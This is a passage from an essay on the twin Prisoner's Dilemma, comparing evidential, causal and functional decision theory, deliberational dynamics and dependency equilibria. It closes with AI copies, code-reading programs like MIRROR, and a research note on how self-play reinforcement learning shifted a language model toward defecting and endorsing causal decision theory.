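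The same thing can happen to Max. To illustrate, let p be his probability of cooperating, and suppose that Moritz's overall probability of cooperating is also p. Let the gap between the two conditional probabilities be 3.2p(1 − p). This is 0.8 when Max is evenly torn, which gives the usual 0.9 and 0.1, and it shrinks to zero as he approaches certainty. Then

V(cooperate) − V(defect) = 0.5p + 3.2p(1 − p)(0.9 − 0.5p) − 0.6

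The acts tie when p is about 0.26 or 0.87. If p starts below 0.26, Max moves towards defecting. If it starts between 0.26 and 1, he moves towards 0.87 and stays there. So if Max starts out evenly torn, he ends up strongly inclined to cooperate but still undecided, and the correlation is weakened but not gone.

Eells responded by giving the agent a sense of urgency that makes her avoid indecision late in deliberation. Huttegger objects that this builds part of her preferences into the way she deliberates, which makes it a new decision theory rather than a defence of the old one. He instead changes Skyrms's assumption that the correlation disappears only as the agent becomes certain of an act. He lets the conditional probabilities move towards each other throughout deliberation, because the agent keeps learning about her own attitudes even when two acts tie.

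A simple version for the twins shows what difference this makes. Suppose that Max starts evenly torn, uses the Darwin rule with V, and loses a tenth of the remaining gap in every round:

| Rounds completed | Chance that Moritz cooperates if Max does | Chance that Moritz cooperates if Max defects | Max's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
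| 10 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

Max leans towards cooperating at first but ends up defecting. Here the two chances approach one half only because the example makes them add up to 1. Huttegger's fuller model lets them vary separately, so both could fall to zero as Max becomes sure that he will defect. He would still defect, because once the two chances are equal, defecting has the same advantage over cooperating in V as in U.

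The result depends on the decision problem. Khan finds that Huttegger's agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem no matter how the conditional probabilities converge, but that in Death in Damascus its choice depends on how they converge. This is because the acts in Death in Damascus can have equal expected utility when act and state are independent, while those in Newcomb's problem can't. Max's acts can't either, so his case resembles Newcomb's problem.

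Huttegger also admits that self-knowledge may not remove all of the correlation. An agent might believe that hidden factors influence her choice and that the predictor knows about them. She then doesn't expect to act with what Huttegger calls "integrity", which means acting only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she endorses. For example, Max might suspect that he and Moritz share an impulsive streak that sometimes overrides their reasoning.

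If Moritz is equally good at matching either act, hidden influence keeps Max cooperating only while the gap stays above 7/13, or about 0.54, which corresponds to the earlier threshold of 10/13 for a match. With Lewis's boxes of money, a gap of just over 0.001 would be enough. The tickle defence is therefore much easier to sustain for Max than for Lewis's prisoners, because it can leave over half of the possible correlation unexplained and still lead him to defect.

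### When the twins are certain to match

None of this applies if Max is certain that Moritz will match him. Max then gives probability zero to the two outcomes in which they choose differently, and Skyrms argues that coherent deliberation can't raise a probability from zero.

In the argument, a bettor asks Max, before he deliberates, for a ticket that pays $1 if the twins choose differently. Max thinks this can't happen, so he considers the ticket worthless and gives it away. If deliberation later raises his probability of a mismatch to 0.2, he will consider 20 cents a fair price and buy the ticket back. He then loses 20 cents whatever the twins do. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and they commonly treat vulnerability to one as a sign of incoherent beliefs.

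Skyrms uses this to prove that no coherent model of deliberation can make V and U agree in the limit from every coherent starting point, if the probabilities of states given acts change continuously. In his example, a "nice demon" predicts which of two acts the agent will choose and arranges a reward for that act, worth 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. The agent is certain the demon is right, so these are the acts' V values throughout. But if she settles on the first act, U is 1 for that act and 0 for the second, since the demon has prepared no reward for the second.

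The example works just as well with perfect twins. However long Max reflects on his own beliefs and desires, the correlation remains, and V stays at 0.9 for cooperating and 0.6 for defecting. If he follows V under the Darwin rule, his odds of cooperating grow by half in every round. As he approaches certainty that he will cooperate, U approaches 0.9 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the theories still disagree about which act is better.

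Huttegger's result therefore doesn't cover perfect twins. His agent's conditional probabilities have to move towards each other, but if they start at 1 and 0, any such movement gives some probability to the twins choosing differently. He notes that under many rules a deliberator who starts with an extreme probability keeps it, and that his result then holds only for "almost all" starting points. The exceptions include perfect twins, the version that people find most persuasive as a case for cooperating.

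Coherence is also a problem for twins who are not certain to match. It requires today's probability to equal the average of the probabilities one expects to have later. In the table above, the probability of a mismatch rises from 0.1 towards 0.5. If Max could foresee that rise, a bettor could exploit it. Huttegger could answer that Max deliberates myopically, an assumption the causal version of the model also needs. That answer doesn't help a perfect twin, because the bettor who gets a ticket for nothing takes no risk and doesn't need to foresee anything.

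Skyrms mentions the possible response that a rational decision-maker could not have such extreme beliefs. This is plausible for two people, since nobody has good enough grounds to be certain that someone else will choose as she does. But it makes the agreement between the theories fragile, because a Max who is certain of a match cooperates by V, while one with the slightest doubt may eventually defect.

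### Equilibria for correlated choices

Wolfgang Spohn suggested in 2003 that game theorists should leave such correlations in place and work out what players should do given them. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus develop his proposal in *Dependency Equilibria*. A Nash equilibrium treats the players' choices as probabilistically independent. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over their choices that may be correlated, and in which every act with positive probability maximizes V for the player who might do it.

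The definition uses probabilities conditional on each act, which are undefined when the act has probability zero. Spohn and colleagues therefore approach the distribution through a sequence of others that give every act positive probability. For Max and Moritz, let mutual cooperation have probability 1 − e and mutual defection probability e, where e is small. V is 0.9 for cooperating and 0.6 for defecting, and these values stay the same as e shrinks to zero, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

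Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If the choices are independent and both players are almost sure to defect, V is close to 0 for cooperating and 0.6 for defecting. There are also mixed equilibria between these extremes. One is the state in which Max got stuck, with a probability of cooperating of about 0.87, if Moritz is in the same state. So the concept allows twins to cooperate but doesn't require it. Spohn and colleagues note that cooperation becomes the only rational choice if one adds a rule that players should pick an equilibrium that can't be improved for one player without making the other worse off.

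They expect game theorists to accuse such players of "magical thinking", the belief that one's own choice influences the other player's. They answer that a correlation can come from a common cause. The two prisoners in the original story may have committed crimes together for years and shaped each other's beliefs and desires. Those beliefs and desires cause their choices, so the choices can be correlated although neither affects the other.

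This answers the charge, because Max can expect Moritz to match him without believing in magic, but it doesn't show that Max should maximize V. Eells starts from the same kind of common cause and concludes that a player who knows her own mental set-up should stop treating her act as evidence. Spohn and colleagues reply that being aware of one's own state isn't like receiving a private report about the world. In their model, a player asks whether another state, with the choice that goes with it, would have a higher conditional expected utility, rather than first observing her state and then asking which act is best given it. A causal decision theorist can accept all this and still say that Max, whatever state he is in, has only his own act left to choose.

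They also adapt Skyrms's dynamics. Each player starts with a joint distribution over everyone's choices, values acts by V and shifts probability towards the better ones. They show that any state this deliberation leaves unchanged is a dependency equilibrium, but they don't guarantee that deliberation will reach one. Rules like Skyrms's adjust each player's probabilities separately, which can gradually weaken the correlation, so they add a rule that shifts probability directly to combinations in which every player's act is a best response. Suppose Max gives mutual cooperation and mutual defection a probability of 0.5 each and sets the rule's index of caution at 1. The probability of mutual cooperation then rises to 0.75, then 0.875, and on towards 1, while the probability of a mismatch stays at zero, as Skyrms's theorem requires.

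## What changes when the twins are copies of an AI agent?

Lewis's list of possible replicas included a pattern of bits in a computer. Nobody can yet replicate a person that way, but anyone who has an AI agent's files can make a perfect copy of it. *Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy it, place the two copies far apart and give both exactly the same inputs. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself.

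Unlike human twins, who can always doubt that they will make the same choice, these copies have almost no reason for doubt, because only a malfunction could make their outputs differ. The copying also happens at a specific time, and before then the agent or its makers can choose a rule that both copies will follow.

### One computation, run twice

Carlsmith argues that the agent controls what its copy does, though no signal could reach the copy in time. Whatever the agent writes on its whiteboard will also appear on the copy's, and it couldn't make the two boards differ even if it were offered ten million dollars. He concludes that defecting would be crazy.

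*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) builds a theory of choice on a similar idea. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. Suppose Max is now a program and Moritz is its exact copy, with the same payoffs as before. Both compute the same function, so either both cooperate and Max gets 0.9, or both defect and Max gets 0.6. Max should therefore cooperate under FDT.

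EDT gives the same advice here, but it differs from FDT in other cases. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a homeowner hears a rumor that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumor is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if the rumor is false and she will pay, or the rumor is true and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying would be excellent evidence that she has no termites, so she should pay under EDT. Under FDT and CDT she should keep her money, because her decision doesn't affect whether the termites are there. In FDT, a correlation matters only if the thing correlated with the agent's decision depends on her own decision function, which is true of a copy's act but not of an infestation.

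A causal theorist advises the copies to defect, as Lewis advised human prisoners, because two outputs can be guaranteed to agree without either causing the other.

FDT has its own difficulty, because Max may have to suppose something logically impossible to evaluate cooperating. If the function outputs "defect" on this input, it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 must be 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such suppositions, and they call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They add that mathematicians reason about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even when it turns out to be true.

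Dweomite, a reader of Carlsmith's essay, made a related objection. Carlsmith dismisses the two mixed outcomes as impossible, but the program is already fixed, so one of the two matching outcomes is impossible too. This is correct, but it is also a problem for CDT. Comparing a deterministic agent's acts under any theory requires supposing that the agent does something it won't do. The theories differ in what else they change. CDT changes Max's act and its effects but not an identical computation on another machine, while FDT changes that computation too.

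Part of this disagreement is about who is deciding. If Max is a single run of the program, it cannot influence Moritz's run. If the agent is the program itself, as another reader, Vladimir Nesov, suggests, both acts result from its output, and a causal theorist could endorse cooperating too.

### Copies that are not quite alike

FDT's argument requires both players to compute the *same* function. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that real agents will rarely do so. No real agent can follow the ideal theory exactly, so each takes shortcuts that suit its computing power. Two agents with different shortcuts compute different functions, so neither one's output determines the other's. FDT then recommends defecting, since defecting dominates. An evidential version of the theory can still recommend cooperating, because two approximations of one ideal may be strongly correlated.

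The obvious reply is that the two agents might, for all they know, be using the same shortcuts. The post answers that there are too many possible shortcuts, and that the slightest difference is enough to break the link. How likely a shared function has to be depends on the payoffs, though. Let s be Max's probability that Moritz computes the same function, and q the probability that Moritz cooperates if it doesn't. FDT then favors cooperating if and only if

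0.9s + 0.5q(1 − s) > 0.6

s has to exceed two thirds if a Moritz with a different function would certainly defect, but only a quarter if it would certainly cooperate. With Lewis's boxes of money, anything above one in a thousand is enough. The post's argument is therefore strong for agents from different developers who play for modest stakes, but much weaker for two runs of one model, which share all their shortcuts.

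Even two runs of one model usually get different prompts or play different roles. The post suggests that an agent could handle this by choosing a policy for both roles at once, such as "cooperate as player 1 and cooperate as player 2". Similarity may not be enough for different models to cooperate. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) studied AI systems that have to take each other into account without communicating. A reader credited the paper with showing that models are inclined to cooperate with similar reasoners, but pointed out that different models would also need other, possibly quite advanced, abilities to cooperate successfully.

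### Choosing a rule before the copying

Suppose that Max follows CDT. On Monday it learns that engineers will copy it on Tuesday and that it will play against the copy on Wednesday. It can install a rule on Monday that the copy will inherit. Installing a rule to cooperate would *cause* both programs to cooperate, which is worth 0.9 to Max, while a rule to defect would cause both to defect, which is worth 0.6. CDT itself therefore favors installing the cooperative rule.

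The comparison assumes that the rule can't depend on whether the agent is the original or the copy. If it could, a selfish Max that expected to remain the original would do even better with "defect if you are the original, cooperate if you are the copy", which would give the original a payoff of 1 and the copy 0.

If Max first thinks of installing a rule on Wednesday, it is too late, because installing it then has no effect on Moritz. Moritz will probably install the same rule, but under CDT Max must disregard that correlation, so he faces the original dilemma again.

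The limit applies even to rules that Max adopts early enough. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay, dxu, points out that a causal agent who redesigns itself will still ignore any correlation that existed before the redesign. If the engineers had also made a copy on Sunday, under Monday's rule Max would cooperate with Tuesday's copy and defect against Sunday's, even though both might be equally certain to match it, because what Max does on Monday affects only Tuesday's copy.

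Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT. They think a correct theory should recommend its own use, but CDT recommends that its followers abandon it for future problems and keep it for those already under way. They report that two causal decision theorists, Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept the inconsistency as rational.

A good reason to accept it is that a disposition can be worth having and still lead to a bad act. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* adapts a story from Derek Parfit in which Tom always carries out his threats. He straps on a bomb and orders his neighbour Joe to shine his shoes. Joe later takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, and Tom, who can see this, leaves him alone. Then a mental glitch leads Tom to threaten him again. Taking the pill was sensible, but ignoring this threat will kill them both. Similarly, the advantage of 0.9 over 0.6 shows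 that the cooperative rule was worth installing on Monday, but not that cooperating is rational on Wednesday. Carlsmith doesn't use this advantage to argue that cooperating is rational, since he thinks his argument for cooperating is just as good after the copying as before.

In practice, an AI agent has usually been copied before any deliberation starts. A company may run thousands of instances of a model at once, none of which existed when the company trained the model. Only the developers can still choose a rule for all the copies.

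### A program that recognizes its copies

Howard (1988) gave an example of such a rule in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. He imagined a tournament of computer programs in which each can read its opponent's code before it moves. Each program gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 points and its opponent gets 0. Howard's program, MIRROR, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect all play one another, each MIRROR gets 13 points and each defector gets 9. A small group of invading programs also can't exploit a population of MIRRORs.

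Howard's program MIRROR stores only the first part of itself as quoted text. This avoids an infinite regress, in which a program's description of itself would have to include a description of the description, and so on. MIRROR checks that its opponent begins with the stored text and continues with the same text in quotation marks. Howard's BASIC version takes 37 lines.

A causal decision theorist can submit MIRROR, because her opponent's program will read whatever she submits, so her choice affects how it plays. Against MIRROR, a second MIRROR earns 2 and any other program earns at most 1. *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) credits Moshe Tennenholtz with the general 2004 result that two programs of this kind are in equilibrium. On Wednesday, Max has no such influence, because Moritz acts without checking what Max is about to do.

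MIRROR has the same weakness as FDT among approximate reasoners. Adding a few blank spaces to the code creates a new type, and the two types defect against each other. Howard suggested comparing only the parts of the programs that handle the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Nakayama later defined a program that also recognizes similar programs. It is hard to cooperate with a much wider range of programs without including some that will exploit the cooperation.

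### Populations without a chooser

A cooperative rule can also spread without anyone choosing it. In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), Skyrms applied Max's payoffs to a population whose members have fixed strategies and leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. The share of each strategy then changes by the Darwin rule, and whether cooperation spreads depends on who meets whom.

If members meet at random, a strategy's average payoff is its causal expected utility, with each strategy's share of the population as its probability. Starting from one half, the share of cooperators falls in each generation exactly as Max's probability of cooperating fell in each round. If cooperators meet only cooperators and defectors only defectors, the average payoff is the evidential expected utility. Cooperators then earn 0.9 and defectors 0.6, so the share of cooperators rises from one half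 to 60%, 69% and 77% in the first three generations, and eventually the whole population cooperates.

The inequality in s and q also covers the cases between these extremes. Here s is the proportion of meetings that pair like with like, with the rest paired at random, and q is the share of cooperators. A few cooperators can spread among defectors only if s is above two thirds, but a population of cooperators can keep defectors out if s is above a quarter.

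Skyrms treats the success of cooperation under perfect pairing as a fact about evolution, not as a reason for a deliberating agent to cooperate. Members of these populations don't choose their strategies, so they never have to ask whether an act would cause them to have a cooperative partner or would only be evidence that they have one.

### Training a language model against itself

Training a language model resembles this kind of selection. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, reports the results of training Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, this way on a Prisoner's Dilemma against another instance of itself.

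The researchers wrote 32 prompts. In some, Kimi ran a market stall and had to hold its price or slash it. In others, it wrote a haiku, and the score depended on whether the poem mentioned a river. None of the prompts used words like "prisoner" or "defect", but Kimi reliably recognized the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each instance earned 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the cooperator lost 1 point, and the defector earned 2 points in half of the prompts and 10 in the other half.

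Kimi made 16 attempts at each prompt in every training step. The researchers graded each attempt by its average score against the other 15, and reinforced it according to how far its grade was above or below the group's average. In any group with both cooperators and defectors, the defectors get higher grades, so training makes defecting more likely. For example, if eight attempts cooperate and eight defect, and defecting against a cooperator is worth 2, each cooperator averages about −0.07 and each defector about 1.07. Training converged after 70 steps.

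Kimi's answers about decision theory changed along with its play. When asked in 1,000 samples which decision theory is correct, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as it was before training. The researchers also gave it the 130 questions about attitudes in DTBench, a benchmark that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. Twenty-four answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The claim that cooperating with a twin is irrational appeared in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards.

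Stronger models have so far been less likely to favor CDT. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 samples. The researchers didn't train either model on the game, so these results don't show how easily training would change their answers.

The note doesn't discuss Skyrms, but its grading scheme is close to his random-pairing dynamics. The group's average serves as the status quo, and an act that earns more than this average becomes more likely. Suppose that Kimi cooperates 90% of the time and that defecting alone is worth 2. In a large group, cooperating earns 0.8 on average and defecting earns 1.8, which are the causal utilities of the two acts. The group's average is 0.9, which is the value of the status quo. With these payoffs, the average always equals the share of attempts that cooperate, so it falls towards zero as training proceeds, as Max's expected payoff did.

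Skyrms's deliberator moves towards defection because she values acts by their effects, whereas this training doesn't require Kimi to have any view about value. A defecting attempt gets the higher grade whatever reasoning led to it, so it is unsurprising that Kimi learned to defect. Its answers to abstract questions also changed, which is more interesting.

EDT does not always favor cooperating with a copy of this kind either. A language model's output is partly random, so two instances with the same prompt have the same probability of cooperating but can still act differently. If Kimi knew that its own probability was exactly 90%, it would learn nothing more about the other instance from its own choice, and EDT would recommend defecting. This is the tickle defence with a known probability in place of known beliefs and desires. If Kimi knew only that its probability was either 0 or 1, EDT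 would recommend cooperating. If it thought every probability equally likely, it should expect the other instance to match its choice two times in three. With these payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating only when the chance of a match is above three in four, so it would recommend defecting.

Always cooperating isn't the best shared rule in the half of the prompts where defecting alone is worth 10. In those prompts, instances that all cooperate with probability p average 9p − 8p² points each. This is 1 if they always cooperate, but about 2.5 if they cooperate 56% of the time. Some defection would therefore have benefited all the instances, but training led to far more defection than that.

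The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They chose a very simple set-up so that the effect would be easy to observe, and they think it very unlikely that companies will train models on games like these. Ordinary training with several agents could push in the same direction on a far larger scale, but the push might be much weaker and noisier, and developers might easily override it. The researchers have no good estimate of how strong it would be.

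As a countermeasure, they also suggest that developers train a model to pick the policy it would want every instance in its position to follow, and then to follow it. When defecting alone is worth 2, such a model would always cooperate, so training would have no defections to reinforce. When defecting alone is worth 4, the best shared policy is to cooperate three times in four, and a model that can't randomize reliably could still drift into defection. The researchers think it would be dangerous to teach a model to randomize internally, so they propose giving it an external source of random numbers.
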